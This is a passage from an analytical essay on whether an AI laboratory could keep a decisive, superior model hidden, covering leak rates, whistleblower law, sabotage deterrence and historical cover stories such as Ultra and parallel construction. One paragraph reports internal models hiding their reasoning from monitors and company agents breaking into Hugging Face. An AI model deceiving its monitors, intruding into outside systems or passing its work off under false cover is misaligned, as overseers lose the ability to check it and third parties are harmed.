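The public record provides a rough alternative to Grimes's figure. From January 2023 to November 2026, outsiders exposed stronger, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic about five times: Q*, Orion, Mythos, and the models Mills described at each company. Over nearly eight company-years, that is about 0.64 exposures per company per year. If an average of 2,000 people at each company could have revealed the secret, which is a guess, *p* is about 320 per million, almost 80 times Grimes's lowest estimate and fairly close to his figure for the FBI laboratory.

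The table uses *pN* as the yearly rate. Its first results column covers eleven weeks, the time between OpenAI's and Anthropic's big mathematical announcements.

| Leaks per million people per year | People who know | Exposed within 11 weeks | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 (Grimes) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 4.09 (Grimes) | 5,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| 320 (AI laboratories) | 50 | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |
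| 320 (AI laboratories) | 1,000 | 7% | 27% | 80% |
| 320 (AI laboratories) | 5,000 | 29% | 80% | Over 99% |

With only five events, the true rate could be a third as high or more than twice as high by chance alone. The companies also expected to sell most of these models soon, so their staff may have seen little harm in talking. People guarding a decisive advantage would be more careful. On the other hand, the count leaves out every leak to a foreign intelligence service.

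Renaissance Technologies, which owns the Medallion fund, shows that a motivated group can keep secrets much better than the laboratories did. If its roughly 300 employees had leaked at the laboratories' rate, its trading methods would have had a 94% chance of coming out over 30 years, but nobody has published them. Renaissance pays its people extremely well, though it once sued two physicists who had left for a competitor. It has also never had to hide that it is good at trading.

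### Fewer people, and leaks nobody believes

Grimes thought that secrets last mainly because few people know them. The table is consistent with this, since 50 people could probably keep a lead hidden for years. But it is hard to see how a laboratory could use a superior model widely while so few people knew about it, because colleagues who worked with the company's models every day would notice if one suddenly became far better.

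A laboratory could divide the work so that most employees saw only part of it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to do this throughout the project, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss one another's problems so that the work would go faster. Fuchs and Hall both benefited from that openness. But stricter rules would have slowed the project, and a laboratory whose lead is only months long may lose it if its work is delayed.

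A company could also replace staff with AI workers, which the essay on secret intelligence explosions predicted it would control completely. Recent events make that control look less certain. Sources told Mills that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to the people monitoring them, and OpenAI's agents exposed an unreleased model by breaking into Hugging Face. The staff who were replaced could also reveal the lead. According to thezvi, fired OpenAI employees were among that week's interviewees, in the same issue that covered the company's dismissal of three safety researchers.

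A secret can also survive because people hear it and don't believe it. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions to famous crimes that changed few minds, since false confessions are also common. The Manhattan Project's security officers investigated about 1,500 cases of loose talk. If any leak were enough to expose a secret, as Grimes assumes, the project would have been public knowledge almost at once. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article about a mysterious city in New Mexico run by Oppenheimer. It repeated rumours about chemical weapons, explosives and a ray that stopped engines, and readers had no way to tell which to take seriously.

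Intelligence agencies are harder to fool in this way than newspaper readers, because they can compare a rumour with other evidence, such as a laboratory's chip purchases or a run of unusual successes. A suspicion too weak to convince the public may still lead an agency to try harder to recruit an insider.

Hagen also repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy that eventually comes out has not necessarily failed, because it needs to stay secret only until it has achieved its purpose. A trader with an eleven-week lead could keep the profits after a leak in the twelfth week, but a codebreaker would lose the source of intelligence.

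### What the law protects

Under California's SB 53, large AI developers also may not punish employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. The law doesn't protect employees who tell a newspaper, and a large lead is not in itself a catastrophic danger. An employee who revealed a lead to a journalist could still face a lawsuit over trade secrets.

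The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when there is imminent danger. But if the Act doesn't cover a model used only internally, there might be no breach to report. These laws make it safer to tell a regulator about a dangerous model. A regulator that received such a report would learn of the lead, but the company's rivals might not.

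### What exposure could bring

Politicians responded to Mills's article within hours. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the employees to speak to the public directly, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to put off action until next year. A government that learned one of its companies was hiding a much stronger AI could go further by inspecting the laboratory or taking control of it.

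A foreign government might attack the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to spy on a rival's project first, then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting training runs, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and propose it as a means of deterrence. They also advise building data centres far from cities.

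A rival's threat to attack would not restrain a government that was confident in its secrecy. If a spy then exposed the project late, the rival would have to choose quickly between attacking and accepting defeat. Hidden leads therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous than open leads do.

Critics at RAND replied in 2025 that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this scheme requires a state to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. The attack might also achieve little, because the model's builders and copies of the model could survive. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered that a state can deter a rival's projects without perfect knowledge of them, and that the alternatives are worse.

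A physical attack is at least plausible. Gladstone's researchers heard an estimate that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. An outage that long would matter a great deal to a laboratory with a lead of less than a year.

But a state with a spy in the laboratory risks losing the spy if it attacks, since the victim would start looking for the source. The Soviet Union had at least two spies at Los Alamos and used them to copy the bomb, which it tested in August 1949. During the war it was an ally of the United States and didn't want to delay a weapon meant for Germany, so its decision not to sabotage the project is weak evidence about what an enemy would do. Still, a rival that is only slightly behind and can read the leader's research would often gain more by catching up quietly. It would be more likely to choose sabotage if it could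 see the lead but couldn't copy it, perhaps because it lacked the chips.

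## Could cover stories like Ultra's hide what came from AI?

Even after a secret leaks, a rival may keep its old explanation for what it has seen. The Allies gave the Germans explanations that were easy to keep. Their cover stories for Ultra usually met four conditions:

- The observer already believed in the alternative source.
- That source could have produced the result.
- Results did not come more often than the source could deliver.
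- Few people knew the truth.

German officers already believed that the Allies had radar and reconnaissance aircraft, either of which could find a ship. The loss of three supply ships on one day in June 1941 made that explanation less plausible, because chance sightings rarely come so close together. Anyone passing off an AI's work as something else would likewise need a source that others already believe in, that could produce such work, and that could plausibly produce it as often as it appears.

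### Carrots and night fighters

During the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain from September 1940 to May 1941, British night fighters began to carry small radar sets. John Cunningham, the best-known pilot to use one, shot down 20 aircraft, 19 of them at night. The government told newspapers that pilots like him saw well in the dark because they ate a lot of carrots, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Carrots Can’t Help You See in the Dark*.

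Cunningham said after the war, in an account quoted by Smithsonian magazine, that the Air Ministry had nicknamed him "Cat's Eyes" to cover up the radar. One victory at night could have been luck, but he said the ministry felt it had to explain his success once he had shot down two or three aircraft.

The carrot story probably didn't fool any Germans. John Stolarczyk, who runs an online carrot museum and traced the story to the Ministry of Information, has found no evidence that they believed it. Bryan Legate, a curator at the RAF Museum, doubts that the British meant to fool them. The Germans knew about British radar on the ground and would not have been surprised to find it in aircraft. In 1941 they recovered a radar set from a British aircraft that had made an emergency landing in France, according to Live Science.

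The British public was easier to convince. The story was partly true, since a severe lack of vitamin A causes night blindness and carrots supply the vitamin. The government also wanted people to eat carrots, which were plentiful while sugar and butter were short. But no diet lets a pilot find a bomber several miles away in the dark, which a German radar engineer would know and a newspaper reader might not. The owner of a secret AI would likewise find it easier to mislead journalists than a rival laboratory.

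People close to the secret could guess it too. Their Finest Hour (2024), an Oxford University collection of family memories, includes one about an RAF instrument technician who offered to check Cunningham's aircraft. Specialists stopped him, and he concluded that it carried secret equipment for seeing at night. He kept his guess to himself until the war ended. The details are unreliable, since the family remembers a Spitfire and Cunningham made his name in a Beaufighter.

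### Parallel construction

Reuters (2013) revealed that a secretive unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was giving police across the country tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a huge database of telephone records. Agents had instructions to hide the source of the tips from defence lawyers, and sometimes from prosecutors and judges.

A former agent described the method to the reporters, Shiffman and Cooke. Agents learned only that they should look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop at a certain time. They asked the state police to find an excuse to stop it, and a dog searched it for drugs. The agents then pretended that the case had begun with the traffic stop. The DEA's training material called this "parallel construction".

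The story is believable because drivers break minor traffic rules all the time, police stop them for it, and dogs do find drugs. The local officer may know nothing except what the car looks like. The story becomes less believable when such lucky finds happen often. Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked in the DEA unit, told Human Rights Watch for its report *Dark Side* that a random stop is an unlikely explanation when police find 20 kilograms of drugs in a car. But a defendant sees only one stop, and Human Rights Watch had to search court records from around the country to find dozens of rulings that described stops of this kind.

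Some individual cover stories failed by accident. In New Mexico, an officer mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without realising the conversation was being recorded. A man in Arizona learned the truth about his stop only after his conviction, when records came out in a California court.

American courts have mostly tolerated the practice. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that police may stop a car for a traffic violation whatever their real motive. In 2007, a federal appeals court upheld a ruse in which agents staged a traffic accident, the theft of the suspect's car and a police chase to hide DEA surveillance.

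A few defendants have benefited when the truth about an investigation came out. In 2014 an appeals court threw out a guilty plea because officers had unlawfully searched a man after a disguised stop. Agron Hasbajrami had already pleaded guilty when the government told him that its case had involved warrantless surveillance. The judge called the government's earlier notice "misleading" and let him withdraw the plea. A Florida prosecutor dropped a case after learning that the anonymous tip behind it was really an intercept by the National Security Agency, according to *Parallel Construction*, a defence lawyer's article published by Carmichael Legal.

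The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) saw nothing inherently wrong with parallel construction, which means finding the same evidence again by ordinary means, and compared it to checking a confidential tip. It objected to training material that told agents not to share some of the secret analysis with prosecutors. Prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that helps it, and they can't do so if agents mislead them. Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that parallel construction violates the right to a fair trial.

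The 2013 exposure didn't end the practice, since the inspector general found similar instructions still in force six years later. The public had learned how agents hid their sources, but not in which cases they had done so. But defence lawyers now know what to ask. In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts announced a set of ready-made legal motions for uncovering hidden police technology, according to a news report reposted on SoylentNews.

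### When the hidden source is an AI

American police have already passed off AI's work as human work. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in which officers had used software to match faces. In public reports, the officers often wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. One Florida department instructed officers, in a message attached to every search result, not to document the lead. Miami police made at least 186 arrests with the help of these searches over four years, and told only one in 16 of the people arrested about the software.

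Companies sell the software openly, so it was not a hidden lead. But the false accounts lasted for years, even though defence lawyers had good reason to investigate them. Everyone believes that police have witnesses and databases, and each lawyer saw only a few cases. Reporters found the pattern by obtaining the departments' internal records.

The false accounts also hid the software's mistakes. In 2022 a Louisiana detective swore that a "credible source" had pointed him to Quran Reid, who lived in Atlanta. Reid spent six days in jail, accused of using stolen credit cards in a state he said he had never visited. His lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole on his face and the man in the crime scene photograph did not. A judge who knew that the source was a computer match might have asked to see both pictures before signing the warrant. A laboratory that gave its staff an AI's conclusions under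 a human name would take a similar risk, because the staff would check for the wrong kinds of error.

In a newer case, the US Border Patrol collects number plates from roadside cameras and uses an algorithm to pick out cars whose routes look suspicious, according to CBS News' *Border Patrol quietly monitoring U.S. drivers*. Police may then stop the driver for another stated reason. This cover can fail if one officer is indiscreet. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, recounts how an officer who stopped a woman on a long road trip told her that her driving pattern was suspicious.

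### Covers for the main uses of a lead

Each use of a hidden AI lead has an obvious human or conventional explanation.

| Use | Cover story | What it explains well | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Gifted analysts | Almost any single good decision | Repeated knowledge of secret plans |
| Trading | A quantitative fund | Billions of dollars a year | Profits far above the best fund on record |
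| Discoveries | A talented team | A few brilliant results | Hundreds of results in unrelated fields |
| AI research | Ordinary growth in staff and computing | Steadily better models | A sudden large jump in ability |
| Espionage | Another hacker | Most single break-ins | A great many victims at once |
| Weapons | A conventional upgrade | Somewhat better range or accuracy | Wreckage without the supposed new part |

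The best cover story for an AI's work is that gifted analysts did it. Every government employs analysts, outsiders can't measure how good they are, and only a few officials need to know about the AI. A rival that finds the analysis too good is more likely to suspect a spy in its own ranks than an AI.

A cover story of ordinary growth is almost as easy to believe, because people expect AI companies to buy more chips and improve their models. METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but it did so from inside the company. The story's weakness is that thousands of employees might be able to tell that the company had a much better model than it admitted.

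A quantitative fund is a believable cover for an AI's trading profits because Renaissance and Jane Street exist, though price impact limits how much any trader can earn. Outsiders can check whether the strategy a fund describes could have produced its results. Bernard Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large companies and protected them with index options. In the early 2000s the analyst Harry Markopolos worked out that a fund of Madoff's size would have needed more of these options than existed on the exchange. He warned the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly, but the fraud lasted until December 2008, when too many clients asked for their money back. Although the owner of a trading AI would have real profits and Madoff's were invented, his case shows that an impossible explanation can last for years if the people responsible for checking it don't work out whether the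 numbers are possible.

A talented team is a safer cover if it contributes real expertise, because its members can then explain most of the result honestly.

Blaming another hacker may take no effort. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company guessed that the intruder was using an ordinary AI model, though OpenAI had done nothing to suggest this. Faking another hacker's involvement is riskier. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of it matched earlier North Korean code. Within about a month, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the match did not fit the rest of the program and showed that someone had forged it. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

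A conventional upgrade is a believable cover story because armies constantly improve their weapons. But an enemy that recovers a wreck can look for the new engine or sensor, and if it finds neither, it will wonder what else has changed.

The holder of a hidden lead could also admit to using AI but name the wrong model, much as the Allies sometimes credited Ultra intelligence to German codes that were easier to break. For example, a laboratory could credit a discovery to a model that anyone can buy. Rivals would find this easy to believe, and staff would have only one false detail to remember. However, rivals could give the public model the same problem, and if it repeatedly failed, that would be evidence against the story.

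### What the observer believes beforehand

How well a cover works depends heavily on what the observer thought before anything happened. Suppose that a result is certain if a rival has a hidden lead, and happens one time in 50 if it doesn't. Seeing the result multiplies the odds of a hidden lead by 50:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times 50\approx 0.05\qquad \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 50\approx 5.6$$

An observer who began with a belief of 0.1% ends near 5%, and one who began at 10% ends near 85%.

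A cover story makes the result less surprising. If the observer comes to think that a talented team would get such a result one time in five, the result multiplies the odds by only 5. The last two columns give the number of separate results that would make the observer 95% sure.

| Starting belief | After one result, no cover | After one result, with cover | Results needed, no cover | Results needed, with cover |
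|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% | 3 | 7 |
| 1% | 34% | 5% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 85% | 36% | 2 | 4 |

An observer's initial suspicion can matter more than the cover story. After one result, an observer who started at 10% suspicion and heard a good cover story is seven times as suspicious as one who started at 0.1% and heard no cover story.

German cryptographers trusted Enigma because it had an enormous number of settings, so they resembled the observer who starts at 0.1%. They probably learned even more slowly than the table implies, because it treats each result as independent evidence. Once investigators had decided that the Allies had excellent radar, they expected more sinkings, so each new one gave them little reason to suspect that Enigma had been broken.

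Governments and AI companies today are probably closer to the observer who starts at 10%, because they know that laboratories run better models than they sell. If they saw a result that no known person or system could have produced, they would soon suspect that an unknown system had produced it.

But general suspicion of AI also makes hiding a lead easier in one way. An observer who thinks public models are improving fast may correctly suspect that an AI produced the result but assume it was one of those. In the calculation, this raises the chance of the result without a hidden lead from one in 50 to perhaps one in five, as a good cover story does.

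### When people stop believing claims about AI

Frequent false claims about AI also help keep a real AI lead secret. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. The year before, the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined two investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI. After enough cases like these, people may dismiss a true report of an extraordinary AI as another exaggeration.

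Lawyers call a related effect the liar's dividend. Police1's *The liar's dividend*, an article for police officers, explains that the more people hear about fake videos, the more easily a guilty person can claim that a real one is fake. A laboratory could make the same claim about a leaked recording or internal document.

Suppose rumours of a secret superhuman AI would circulate in 90% of years if one existed, and in 60% if none did. Hearing such a rumour would multiply the odds that one exists by only 1.5, raising an observer's estimate from 10% to about 14%. The same rumour would have been much stronger evidence when such rumours were rare.

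False claims about AI weaken only the evidence that observers have to take on trust. A mathematician can still check a proof even if many companies have lied about AI, and an army can still count the missiles that hit it. False claims therefore do more to discredit leaks about a lead than to hide its results, unless the holder uses the lead mainly for things that outsiders can't check, such as research or advice.

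### What a cover costs

Keeping a cover often means giving up part of the gain, as the Allies did when they held back from attacking a target. American police and prosecutors have given up criminal cases in the same way. More than 4,300 times between 2007 and 2015, Baltimore police located phones with devices that imitate phone masts, according to SoylentNews. Under a secrecy agreement, prosecutors were to drop cases rather than reveal the devices in court. The Border Patrol has proposed dropping charges to protect its number-plate cameras, according to the Associated Press.

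A company with investors also risks committing fraud if it uses a cover story. In the United States it can often stay silent lawfully. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case against Macquarie Infrastructure, that investors can't sue over silence alone under the main rule against misleading statements, though they can sue over half-truths. A cover story is riskier than silence because it is a false statement. In the late 1970s the manufacturer Basic publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that such false denials could be unlawful. An AI company that denied having a far better model could face similar claims from anyone who had sold its shares cheaply. A government agency would have less to fear from investors, but prosecutors could lose cases over its cover stories, as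 some did over parallel construction.

A cover story that fails also damages the holder's credibility. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The United States assumed the pilot was dead and announced that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. On 7 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive and recovered parts of the aircraft. President Eisenhower had to admit the truth, and a summit in Paris collapsed on 16 May. The lie was only part of the cause, since Khrushchev was also angry about the flights, but it let him humiliate the Americans in public.

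The damage from a failed cover story continues after the secret is out. The next time something surprising happens, a rival that has caught a laboratory lying may start by assuming a 10% chance that it is hiding something, instead of 0.1%. The rival can also re-examine earlier events it had put down to luck or skill. Miami's prosecutors faced that problem when the *Washington Post* showed them how many arrests had involved facial recognition. They promised clearer disclosure, but said they could not commit to reviewing all 186 cases.
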